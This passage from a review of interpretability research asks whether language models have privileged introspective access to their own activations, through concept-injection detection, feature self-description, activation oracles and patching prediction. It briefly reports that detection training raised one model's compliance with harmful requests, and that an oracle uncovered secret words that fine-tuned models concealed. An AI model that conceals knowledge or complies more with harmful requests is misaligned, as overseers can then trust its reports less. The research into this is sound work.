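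Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to detect and name injected concepts. Before training, it did so in 0.4% of cases and gave false alarms in 6.7%. After training, it succeeded on 85% of concepts it had not seen, with no false alarms in 60 trials. Rivera injected each concept at only one token, so the model had to carry the information forward while it wrote its answer. Rivera notes that these results do not establish that the model represents its own states in the sense Lindsey requires.

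Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, extended the training to seven models. In half of the detection examples, they injected a concept for the model to identify. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one, and the rest had random noise or no injection. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts correctly. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3%. None of the seven gave false alarms on clean inputs.

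They also worked out how easy an injection should be to detect, using a simplified statistical model of how activations vary between prompts. The detectability of a signal is

$$\text{SNR} = \alpha \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and $\Sigma$ describes the ordinary variation in activations. A stronger signal is easier to detect, and so is one in a direction where activations normally vary little. In Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, detection was close to zero below $\alpha = 1$ and above 90% at $\alpha = 2$.

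The direction also has to be close to those used in training for the model to detect it. The researchers built concept vectors with several other methods and scaled them to the size of the original ones. The trained model detected 64% to 96% of those that pointed roughly the same way as the training vectors, and at most 9% of those that did not. It ignored random noise of the same size 94% of the time. So it had learned to recognise a particular family of signals, and would probably not report an unusual activation of another kind.

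Detecting a signal did not help the models resist it. When the researchers steered them towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five models tested gave the wrong answer more often after detection training than before, by 4.3 to 25.4 points. Training also lowered Gemma's score on MMLU from 73.9% to 51.1%, and raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 32B complied with from 1% to 23% without any steering.

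Rivera and Africa call this ability a form of privileged access, but they did not test an outside explainer. A fair test would give the outside model the activations, because the prompt contains no trace of the injection. Their own derivation implies that a simple linear test on the activations should detect the signal, so the information is not available to the model alone.

### Finding the altered sentence

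An injection may also just make a model more likely to say yes when asked whether it detects one. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, checked this in Llama-3.1-8B by asking questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injection shifted the model towards "yes" on these questions almost exactly as much as on the question about injected thoughts, with a correlation of 0.999 between the two shifts. Lindsey had run a similar check on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found no such effect, so the problem may be limited to smaller models.

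Hahami and colleagues therefore used tasks that a model can't solve just by tending to answer "yes". In the first, the model sees ten sentences, one of which has an injection at its tokens, and must give the number of that sentence. In the second, two sentences have injections of different strengths, and the model must pick the sentence with the stronger injection. The researchers trained only on the first task and tested whether the skill carried over to the second. The table shows average accuracy across layers and strengths for one version of the training.

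| Model | Altered sentence, before | Altered sentence, after | Stronger injection, before | Stronger injection, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

The smallest model (1B) improved greatly at finding the altered sentence. A version of the training that also taught it to name the concept raised its accuracy on the comparison task, which it had not been trained on, from 30.2% to 52.2%. Hahami and colleagues present this as evidence that the skill generalises, but guessing would achieve about the same accuracy. The evidence is stronger at the best combination of layer and strength, where the 1B model went from 49.9% to 100% on the comparison task. The 3B and 8B models had already reached 100% on both tasks at their best settings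 before training, so for them the training mainly widened the range of settings that worked.

Models can do well on the sentence task without any training. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports accuracy of up to 88% with ten sentences when the injection was in an early layer, but chance or below when it was in layers 11 to 20. An early injection passes through most of the network along with the sentence, so it may affect the model much as an odd word in the text would. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites a finding that models cannot reliably distinguish changes to their activations from matching changes to their input. If that is the case here, the model may be picking out a strange sentence, which is closer to reading than to observing itself. Hahami and colleagues did not compare the trained models with an outside explainer either.

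### Detecting a signal without knowing what it is

Finding the altered sentence doesn't require knowing which concept was added. Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can often detect an injection without any access to its content. They repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts and without training the models. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama in 31.7%, and neither gave false alarms. But the rate of naming the right concept never exceeded 13.9% for Qwen or 12.9% for Llama.

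Of the 4,733 times that Qwen named a specific wrong concept, 74.8% were "apple". Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "cake" for "bread".

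Other experiments separated detecting an injected concept from naming it. In one, Lederman and Mahowald put the concept's word in the model's own earlier reply, in place of the usual "Ok." This raised correct naming more than detection at every layer they tested. In another, they stopped steering when the model began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in a later layer. Correct names also tended to come later in the response than wrong ones. The researchers conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses the concept, and that it gets the right word mainly because steering keeps pushing it to talk about that concept.

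Even the detection result should be read with caution, because at many layers Qwen was as likely to report that a different model had received an injection as to report one in itself. Lederman and Mahowald set those layers aside, but in 29% of trials at layer 30, one of the better layers, the steered model still claimed to feel as though it had hands. They still think the models detect something, because these rates were lower than the rate at which the model reported an injection in itself.

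*Latent Introspection* argues that a signal without content can't explain all the evidence. In its experiments, a model's choice among nine possible concepts carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about which one the researchers had injected. Perfect identification would carry about 3.2 bits, and blind guessing would carry none. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the effects of an earlier injection can persist in this way, but reply that a concept can become more likely in the model's output without the model recognising that someone injected it.

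Lederman and Mahowald's untrained models rarely named the injected concept, but the best of Rivera and Africa's trained models named 71.2% of new concepts, even though the injection was at a single token before the answer began. Their trained Gemma model still named the right concept 89% of the time when the prompt suggested a different one, so the trained models' answers do depend on the content of the signal. But a model that has learned to reply "I detect the concept of..." might complete the sentence with whatever word the leftover signal makes most likely, just as a steered model starts talking about bread. The detection rates don't show whether the model is doing this or recognising an injected signal.

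## Can a model be trained to describe its own internal features?

Fine-tuning can teach a model to describe its own features. Li and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, and its descriptions of features left out of the training matched the features' real activity slightly better than the existing labels did. Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size trained on the same examples, described Llama's features less well. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier release from the same family, described them as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. The advantage may therefore come from how closely a model's activations match those of the model it describes, rather than from any special knowledge of itself.

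The correct answers are also less certain here than in the experiments with injected concepts, because some of the features' labels are wrong.

### Putting a vector in place of a word

The training builds on SelfIE (self-interpretation of embeddings), a 2024 method by Haozhe Chen, Carl Vondrick and Chengzhi Mao. Before its first layer, a model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's *embedding*. In the version of SelfIE that Li and colleagues use, they replace the embedding of one placeholder token with a vector from deeper in the network, then ask the model about the placeholder. The prompt might be "What is the meaning of the word X?", with the vector in place of X, and the model completes the sentence "The meaning of the word X is". Given a vector for city names, it might complete the sentence with "a large town".

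SelfIE needs no training. It can work because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a direction found at layer 12 may have roughly the same meaning at the start of the network.

The answers depend heavily on the strength of the vector, and the right strength differs from one vector to the next. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) describe a feature that is active on code for handling events, such as mouse clicks. At one strength, untrained SelfIE described it as a small hill or mound of earth. At twice that strength it described an alarm or notification system, and at three times a formal meeting. All three answers were fluent, so a reader could not tell from the text that they were bad.

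### From a feature to a training example

Li and colleagues start with a feature $v$ at layer $\ell$ of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B. Running Llama over many texts gives the feature's activity, $h \cdot v$, on every token. To test a candidate description, they give the description and a text to a *simulator*, another language model that has learned to guess how active a feature would be on each token if the description were right. The best description is the one whose guesses correlate most closely with the real activity:

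$$T(v,\ell) = \arg\max_{E}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{corr}_t\big(a_v(x,\ell,t),\ \hat a(x,t,E)\big)\right]$$

Here $a_v(x,\ell,t)$ is the real activity on token $t$ of text $x$, and $\hat a(x,t,E)$ is the activity the simulator predicts from description $E$. The formula computes the correlation across the tokens of each text, then averages it over texts.

Suppose the text is "we'll go visit NYC" and the real activity on the four tokens is 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.8. Given "city names", the simulator guesses 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9. Given "travel verbs", it guesses 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. To get the correlation, subtract each list's average from its entries, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products, then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares:

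$$r_{\text{city names}} = \frac{0.505}{\sqrt{0.4475 \times 0.57}} \approx 1.00 \qquad r_{\text{travel verbs}} = \frac{-0.155}{\sqrt{0.4475 \times 0.41}} \approx -0.36$$

"City names" scores highest. Correlation compares the pattern of activity, not its overall size, so guessing 0.9 instead of 0.8 for "NYC" barely lowers the score.

Li and colleagues took the training descriptions for Llama's features from Neuronpedia, a public database of features with labels written by a language model. They scored the explainers with the simulator.

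Each training example asks a question such as "What does X mean at layer 12?", with $v$ in place of X and the stored description as the correct answer. The loss has the same form as before, with the vector and its layer as the question:

$$-\log p(E \mid \Pi_\ell v,\ \ell)$$

averaged over features and layers. $\Pi_\ell$ is a linear map, a table of numbers that converts a vector of the target's size into one of the explainer's size. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B doesn't need one. Llama-3.1-70B uses 8,192 numbers per token instead of 4,096, so its map for each layer has about 34 million entries.

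The map can start from random numbers and learn along with the explainer, or it can be trained first, so that it already translates between the two models before the explainer sees any feature descriptions. To train the map first, Li and colleagues ran both models on the same web text and adjusted the map to minimise $\lVert h^{\text{explainer}} - \Pi_\ell\, h^{\text{target}} \rVert$, the distance between the large model's activation and the small model's converted activation.

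### Llama against other explainers

Li and colleagues trained five models to explain Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three kinds of vector. The first was 1,550 held-out features, 50 from each labeled layer. The second was full activations on web text, which the explainers had not seen in training. The third was the difference between a model's activations on two matched sentences, such as one about Paris and one about Rome.

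They also tested two simpler methods for comparison. Nearest neighbour finds the training feature closest in direction to the new vector and copies its label. Untrained SelfIE takes the best of five attempts. The table gives the average correlation between the simulator's guesses and the real activity, multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | Held-out features | Full activations | Activation differences |
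|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random map | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained map | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest neighbour, all layers | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, same layer | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |
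| Untrained SelfIE, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Neuronpedia labels | 43.3 | – | – |

The trained copy of Llama beat nearest neighbour and untrained SelfIE on all three tests. Llama-3.1-70B, an outside model, scored below the 8B model on all three when it used a random map, despite having about nine times as many parameters. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 70B model only with LoRA, but this is unlikely to explain its low scores, because the 8B model did slightly better with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

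The outside models did somewhat worse than Llama on held-out features and much worse on full activations. Qwen was 4.5 points behind Llama on held-out features and 28.6 points behind on full activations, where even the untrained copy of Llama scored twice as high as trained Qwen. Qwen seems to have learned to interpret the kind of vector it trained on, but not Llama's activations in general.

In a second scoring method, GPT-4.1-mini compared each description of a held-out feature with the Neuronpedia label. A person who compared 100 pairs of descriptions made exactly the same choice as GPT-4.1-mini 64% of the time and the opposite choice 3% of the time. (Most of the other cases were ones where only one of them saw a tie.)

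Li and colleagues then read 100 descriptions that GPT-4.1-mini had given the lowest score. Only about 27% were clear mistakes by the explainer. In about 44%, the Neuronpedia label was vague or wrong, in 11% GPT-4.1-mini had misjudged the match, and in 18% the feature was active too rarely to describe easily. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". Neuronpedia's label was about technical terms in computing, while the trained explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

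The experiment also worked with Gemma-2-9B as the target, but Gemma-2-9B was not its own best explainer. Its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 on the comparison with existing labels, while Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. Li and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning gave the model abilities that mattered more than an exact match with the target. Strictly, this result contradicts their Privileged Access Hypothesis, though the best explainer still came from the same model family as the target.

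### How much training data each explainer needs

The gap between Llama and Qwen was widest when training data was scarce. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the full set, Llama reached 71% of its final score on the comparison with Neuronpedia labels. Qwen reached 35% of its own final score, which was lower than Llama's, and nearest neighbour reached 55%. Llama's score at that point was 77% of Qwen's final score.

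Li and colleagues describe self-explanation as about a hundred times more data-efficient than nearest neighbour. That figure comes from a comparison in which Llama, trained on 0.8% of the features, reached 93% of the score of nearest neighbour using all of them. In their other comparison, the two methods performed about equally when Llama had 1,000 features per layer and nearest neighbour had 32,000, a 32-fold difference.

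The saving has practical value because labelling features is expensive. It is weaker as evidence of self-knowledge, because Llama could already interpret many of the vectors before training began. The reported ratios imply that, with 1,024 features per layer, Llama scored about 54 out of 100 and Qwen about 25, while a copy of Llama with no training on the task scored 40. Qwen had to learn the description task and the translation from Llama's activations at the same time, starting from a random map.

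### Does the advantage come from similar activations?

The models in the table rank by their similarity to Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3-8B has the same architecture and nearly the same training. Meta made Llama-3.1-8B by continuing that training with longer texts and more languages. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, which went through a further stage of training, comes a little behind Llama-3-8B, and the models that differ more come last.

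Li and colleagues measured how closely each explainer resembled the target by running both models on the same texts, before fine-tuning the explainer, and comparing their activations at matching points. They calculated the dot product of the two models' activations and the correlation between the activity of the target's features in each model.

| Explainer | Feature activity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
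| Llama-3-8B | 93.7% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.6% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained map | 54.3% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Explainers with more similar activations generally gave better descriptions. The pre-trained map is stronger evidence that this similarity helps, because it changes how well the activations match without changing the model. It raised the 70B model's score from 12.6 to 33.8 on full activations and from 12.2 to 20.6 on activation differences. On held-out features, it brought the 70B model level with Llama-3.1-8B.

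Li and colleagues treat similarity to the target model as a way to quantify privileged access, not as an alternative to it, and they put a copy of the target at the top of the scale. They also speculate that training needs so little data because the model reuses existing circuits and only has to learn to connect its activations with words.

But if privileged access means information that an outside model cannot use, these results don't show it. Llama-3-8B is an outside model, and its performance doesn't drop. The 70B model recovers much of its lost performance when given translated activations, and anyone with access to both models can compute the translation. A simpler explanation is that a vector from Llama is already in a form that Llama's later layers can process, and that other models can process it too if their activations have nearly the same form.

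Early in the project, the explainers were poor at describing vectors from parts of the target other than the residual stream, which fits this account. Li and colleagues suspect that a vector has to come from the same type of location where they insert it. That limit would be odd if the ability came from general access to the model's own workings.

The near-zero similarity figures for Qwen have a weakness, though, because they involve no fitted map. Separately trained networks need not store the same information along the same directions, so the similarity could be zero even if Qwen and Llama represented the same things. Li and colleagues also pre-trained a map only for the 70B model, so their results leave open how much of Qwen's deficit a good map would remove.

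*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) does much more to translate activations for outside models. It trains an adapter, a small network between the two models, that turns one activation from the target into several artificial embeddings for the explainer. The adapter first learns, from 469,000 examples, to make a fixed explainer reproduce the text that produced the activation. Then the adapter and a LoRA on the explainer train together on 950,000 questions about such texts, which the explainer never sees. One question might ask what a person's profession was.

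With this help, other models interpreted a target model's activations almost as well as the target itself. On a measure of overlap in wording with the correct answer, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.286 when it interpreted its own activations. On the same activations, Qwen3-4B, which is half its size, scored 0.274, and Qwen3-14B scored 0.296. Across several target models, self-explanation usually scored slightly higher than explanation by Qwen3-4B, but the authors consider the two largely comparable.

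The ability to answer also transferred between target models. Qwen3-4B first learned a LoRA while interpreting Llama's activations. With that LoRA frozen and only a new adapter trained for Qwen's own activations, it scored 0.260, compared with 0.254 when it trained on its own activations throughout. So most of what was specific to a target was in the adapter.

These questions are easier for an outside model than describing a feature, because they are about the text. A model that can recover the text from the activation can answer them without knowing how the target uses the information. So near-parity on this task doesn't prove that an outside model with well-translated activations would match Llama at describing Llama's features.

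### How little the model has to learn

Pepper and colleagues avoid the changes that fine-tuning makes to an explainer by leaving the model frozen. They train only a small adapter that adjusts the vector before it goes in:

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength and $b$ is a fixed vector, the same for every input. Together they have 4,097 trainable parameters for Llama-3.1-8B. The training data are labelled features, as in Li and colleagues' work, or vectors for about 50,000 Wikipedia topics, built the same way as Lindsey's concept vectors.

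Almost all the improvement came from $b$. On one set of features, the loss was 4.83 for the untouched vectors, 4.54 with $\alpha$ alone, and 1.79 with $\alpha$ and $b$ together. A more complex adapter reduced it only to 1.62. Pepper and colleagues attribute about 85% of the best adapter's gain to $b$, which is the same for every feature and so cannot carry information about a particular one. When they fed in a vector of zeros, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. When they trained on labels in capital letters, the model wrote in capitals and its descriptions were still accurate.

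So most of the improvement in loss came from telling the model what kind of answer to give. But loss depends on a label's wording as well as its meaning, so it understates the vector's contribution. A better test of content is whether a description picks out the right Wikipedia topic from all 50,000. With the simple adapter, the top match was correct for 79.4% of new topics, compared with 1.3% for untrained SelfIE. Since $b$ is the same for every topic, the topic's identity must come from the model's processing of $h$. The frozen model could already do that processing, and a fixed adjustment was enough to elicit it.

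A more flexible adapter, with 16.8 million parameters, did better than the simple one on topics, reaching 93.7%, but not on features. It memorised the feature training set, with a loss of 0.64 on examples it had seen and 1.74 on new ones. The topic vectors vary along only about 200 main directions, which limits what an adapter can memorise, whereas the features spread across nearly the whole space. After training on features, the simple adapter identified the right Wikipedia topic only about 8% of the time.

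Like Li and colleagues, Pepper's team found that descriptions could improve on the labels used for training. They asked the model to write short texts matching each description and checked whether the feature became active. In Llama-3.3-70B, 69.7% of the texts written from the best adapter's descriptions activated the feature, compared with 50.0% for the original labels and 60.4% for the original labels with five paraphrases to choose from. The event-handling feature had a generic label about completing a code snippet, which 51 features shared. Texts written from that label activated the feature 2% of the time, compared with 98% to 100% for the adapter's descriptions. Pepper and colleagues compare this to regression, where a line fitted through many noisy points can be more accurate than any one of them.

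Pepper's team also tested whether the method could reveal a fact that a model uses without writing it. Llama-3.1-8B correctly completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", and the researchers looked for "Plato" in descriptions of its intermediate activations. They used 500 such questions and generated 6,400 descriptions for each, ten at every combination of 32 layers and 20 token positions. The trained adapter produced the missing name at least once for 91.0% of the questions, and untrained SelfIE did so for 56.4%. On questions where both methods succeeded, only about 4% of the adapter's descriptions contained the name, so someone who didn't already know it would have trouble picking it out.

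Pepper and colleagues argue that freezing the model preserves as much privileged access as possible, because the explainer is identical to the target. They didn't compare the explainer with an outside model reading the same vectors, so their results don't show how much of the performance depends on privileged access.

### Activation oracles

Feature descriptions answer a single question, what a vector means. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer any question about activations. Their work extends LatentQA, a method that Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced in 2024. The oracle is a copy of the target with a LoRA. It receives one or more activations and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". To avoid SelfIE's trouble with strength, the researchers add each activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at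 a matching size:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Each oracle trained on about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about a hidden instruction that the target was following. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicted the words just before or after the activation. The oracles were then applied to newly fine-tuned versions of the target that they had never seen. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model.

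The oracles usually answer even when they have little information, and Karvonen and colleagues note that they often guess wrong. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked four oracles to state their confidence as a number, and the numbers were not useful for judging whether an answer was right. Sampling twenty answers and measuring how often they agreed was a much better way to judge this.

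### Whose knowledge is in the description?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, object that an explainer may answer correctly without learning anything about the target from its activations. (This is Millicent Li, not Belinda Li, who led the work on feature descriptions.) The explainer is a language model with its own knowledge, so if it can recover the words "United States" from the target's activations, it can answer that the currency is the dollar even if the target was not representing the dollar.

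In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered questions of this kind from the text alone, averaging 0.64 accuracy across six tasks. A copy trained with LatentQA to answer from activations also averaged 0.64. With Ministral-8B, accuracy was higher from the text alone (0.68) than from activations (0.61). These tasks had been used as evidence that the methods worked, but a model can do them without access to the target model's internals.

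Millicent Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from Llama's activations and used the rebuilt text to answer the questions. This method matched the LatentQA copy on about half of the tasks, so the activations contain enough of the input text to allow this shortcut.

The decisive tests used facts about invented people. The researchers fine-tuned a target on biographies that gave each person a favourite food, sport and so on, but did not give the biographies to the explainer. When the invented facts followed stereotypes, so that a person's name suggested their country, the explainer got 72% of the countries right. When the researchers shuffled the facts between people, it got 3%, and its answers fitted the original stereotypes better than what the target had learned. When the foods and countries were invented too, it got nothing right.

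They also tried giving the facts to the explainer instead of the target. A faithful explainer should then have failed, but it answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had few possible values, at most ten in the largest version of the dataset. But scores as high as 45% suggest that the explainer was also using its own knowledge.

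Karvonen and colleagues reran the shuffled test with activation oracles that had more varied training. Accuracy on open questions rose from about 5% without training to about 14% for the open models, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. The oracles came from the original model and had not seen facts about the invented people, so some information came from the activations. It was a small part of what the target models had learned, since the open targets answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly.

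Millicent Li and colleagues also tried using one model to explain another, and the result fits the activation-similarity account. They used LatentQA to train Ministral on Llama's activations, without a separate map between the two models. Ministral's accuracy was between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six tasks, while Llama scored between 0.41 and 0.84 when interpreting itself. Ministral can answer most of the questions when it sees the text, so its problem was reading the activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, which did train a substantial adapter, found almost no such gap, though on different questions.

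The objection takes a different form for the feature descriptions of Belinda Li and colleagues. A feature vector comes without an input text, so the explainer can't recover the text and look up the answer, as it can in the dollar example. But it may still describe what the vector would mean in its own processing, regardless of what it means in the target's. When the explainer is a copy of the target, the two meanings are the same, so a correct description doesn't show which one the explainer is describing. For Llama-3-8B they are nearly the same, which would explain why it does so well. Distinguishing them would require features that mean one thing in Llama-3.1-8B and another in Llama-3-8B. An explainer that only interprets vectors as its own would describe those features incorrectly when explaining the other model, while one that had learned about the target from the training examples could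 still get them right.

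## Can a model predict what happens when its activations or its prompt are changed?

After fine-tuning, a model can often predict how its answer would change if researchers replaced one of its activations or removed a hint from its prompt. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on both tasks, and it predicted the exact outcome 64.0% of the time for activations and 83.4% for hints. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, scored 54.1% and 58.1%. Llama also explains itself better than Qwen explains it. But on the activation task, more than half of the advantage of explaining itself remains even if the model never receives the replaced activation. This suggests that a copy of the target model does well largely because it can predict the target's ordinary answer.

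For both tasks, the researchers get the correct answers by running the experiment and recording what the target model did. These answers are more reliable than the labels for feature descriptions, which are sometimes wrong.

### Replacing an activation

The sentence pairs, such as the one about Paris and Rome, come from CounterFact, a public collection of facts. Both prompts in a pair tell the model to reply with one of France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or "unknown", so the answers are easy to compare.

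To get enough cases in which the output changes, Li and colleagues replace activations at several neighbouring layers at once. They divide the target's layers into four blocks, of nine layers each for Qwen and eight for Llama. Suppose they choose the token "Paris" and Qwen's second block, layers 10 to 18. They run Qwen on the Rome prompt, save the nine activations at "Rome", and average them:

$$v = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{\ell=10}^{18} h_{\ell,\text{Rome}}$$

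Then they run Qwen on the Paris prompt and replace the activation at "Paris" with $v$ at all nine layers. Averaging means the explainer needs only one vector, but it makes the intervention more artificial. Activations normally differ from layer to layer, and here each replacement erases what the layer just computed for that token.

The explainer receives the Paris prompt, the token, the layers and $v$, which replaces a placeholder word's embedding as in the feature task. If Qwen now answers "Italy" instead of "France", the correct reply is that the most likely output would change to Italy. If Qwen still answers "France", the correct reply is that the output would remain unchanged from France.

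A reply has two parts, whether the output changes and what it is, and *exact match* requires both to be right. "Change to Spain" would be right about the change and wrong about the content. The researchers also score the content alone, and they score the first part with an F1 measure. For each of the two possible replies, "changed" and "unchanged", this is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

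where $TP$ counts the cases in which the explainer gave that reply correctly, $FP$ those in which it gave it wrongly, and $FN$ those in which it should have given it and didn't. The final score is the average of the two. On an evenly split test set, an explainer that always replied "unchanged" would score 67 on one reply and 0 on the other, for an average of 33. Untrained Qwen scored 24.4, so it is a very weak baseline.

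### What the explainer relies on

Li and colleagues also trained versions of each self-explainer without one of its inputs. The table gives exact match in per cent.

| Explainer | Qwen3-8B as target | Llama-3.1-8B as target |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 64.0 | 48.6 |
| The target itself, without the vector | 59.9 | 45.2 |
| The target itself, without the layers | 65.0 | 49.7 |
| The target itself, without the token | 63.9 | 47.3 |
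| The other model | 54.1 | 41.7 |
| The target itself, untrained | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Withholding the layers or the token from the explainer made little difference, probably because it can infer them. When the researchers trained Llama to name the token and the block of layers from the text and the vector, it got both right 98.7% of the time.

The result for the vector is more surprising. When Qwen explained itself without the vector, it lost only 4.1 points and still beat Llama, which had the vector, by 5.8. When Llama explained itself without the vector, it lost 3.4 points and stayed 3.5 ahead of Qwen. Yet the vector is the only input that contains any information from the second sentence. An explainer that sees only the Paris prompt can't tell whether the patch came from a sentence about Rome or Madrid.

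It can still answer many questions. When the patch has no effect, the correct content is the target's ordinary answer, which a copy can work out by answering the prompt itself. The location of the patch is also a strong clue to whether the output will change. In the training data for Llama, patching the token for the second sentence's answer ("Italy" in the example) changed the output in all 1,339 cases. In the last block of layers, patching an option that belonged to neither sentence left the output unchanged in 541 of 604 cases.

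These counts from the paper's appendix are far from even, although its main text describes an even split between changed and unchanged cases at each token position and block. By these counts, a rule using only the type of token and the block of layers would correctly predict "changed" or "unchanged" on about 82% of Llama's test items. To apply the rule, an explainer would have to know which option belongs to the second sentence, which it might learn from the vector. Llama's F1 score was 77.5 when explaining itself, and Qwen's was 75.1 when explaining Llama. F1 is a different measure from accuracy, but these scores give no sign that either model did better than the rule.

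So another model could infer much of what it needs. It can probably recall that Paris is in France, it can learn from the training examples which locations matter, and if it can read the vector, it can also guess the new answer. It can't easily infer when the target's ordinary answer is unusual because the target gets a fact wrong or tends to answer "unknown". The scores fit this explanation only partly. With Llama as the target, the self-explainer led by 2.4 points on whether the output changes and by 7.0 on its content, as expected if its main advantage were access to its own answers. With Qwen as the target, the leads were 6.3 and 5.6, so Qwen was also better at predicting when a patch would matter.

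The experiments lack an obvious test, which is giving an outside explainer the text and the location but no vector. If Llama did as well without Qwen's vector as with it, the vector would be adding nothing to its predictions, and the comparison between the two models would mostly measure how well each predicts from the text.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows why such controls matter. It re-examines studies in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. One of those studies, which also used CounterFact facts, paired a false statement with a fact the model knew, measured how strongly each registered across the layers, and sorted the measurements into three groups. The model then had to predict the group from 30 examples in its prompt. Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time for the true fact and 42% for the false one. A linear classifier given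 only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% and 50% of the time. The classifier could learn from up to 450 examples, which helped it, but it had no access to the model's later layers.

In another study, the labels came from a direction in the model's activations that separated ethical from unethical actions. When Singh's team defined the direction using shuffled labels, so that it no longer matched anything obvious in the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label. Li's patching task differs from both studies because its explainers were fine-tuned and its labels describe the effects of an intervention. But those labels may also be predictable from the model's input, even though they come from inside the model.

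### Removing a hint

The second task is the MMLU hint task. Suppose Qwen answers B to the question about the first US president with the hint and A without it. The explainer should then say that removing the hint would change the most likely output to A. If it says the output would stay B, it is wrong about both whether the answer changes and what the new answer is. If it says the output would change to C, it is right only that the answer changes.

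The explainer sees the question and the hint but not the target's answer. To get an item right, the explainer has to work out, without writing any reasoning, whether the target would follow the hint and what it would answer otherwise.

The table gives exact match for both targets. The researchers used chat versions of the models for this task.

| Explainer | Qwen3-8B as target | Llama-3.1-8B as target |
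|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 83.4 | 63.8 |
| The other model | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| The target itself, untrained | 8.9 | 8.1 |

Despite the attempt to balance the cases, Qwen's test set had 929 questions where removing the hint changed the answer and 466 where it didn't. The hinted letter was random, so about a quarter of the time it would have matched the answer Qwen was going to give anyway, and removing it should change nothing. The hint therefore disagreed with Qwen on around 1,050 questions, and Qwen's answer changed on 929, so Qwen followed the hint nearly every time they disagreed.

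This makes Qwen's hint task simpler than it looks. If the target almost always follows the hint, the explainer only needs to know what the target would answer without it. If that answer is the hinted letter, the output stays the same, and otherwise it changes. A copy of Qwen can find out by answering the question and ignoring the hint. Llama has to guess which questions Qwen gets wrong and what wrong answers it gives. The content scores, which depend on predicting Qwen's answer without the hint, were 90.6 for Qwen and 71.6 for Llama.

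The hint in Llama's prompt gave the letter only as the answer to another question, so an explainer of Llama probably has to predict more often whether the hint will work. That may be why Llama scored nearly 20 points lower at explaining itself than Qwen did.

In *Introspective Coupling*'s version of the hint task, the correct explanations for Qwen3-8B and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B were identical on 53% of questions, so a model that ignored its training data and described its own behaviour would match the other about half the time. The outside explainers in Li's experiment scored only slightly higher, at 58.1 and 56.7. The two studies used different hints, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that each model learned little about the other's particular answers from tens of thousands of examples. Similarly, the cross-trained models of Binder and colleagues made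 predictions that resembled their own behaviour more than the target's.

### Is Qwen simply better at the task?

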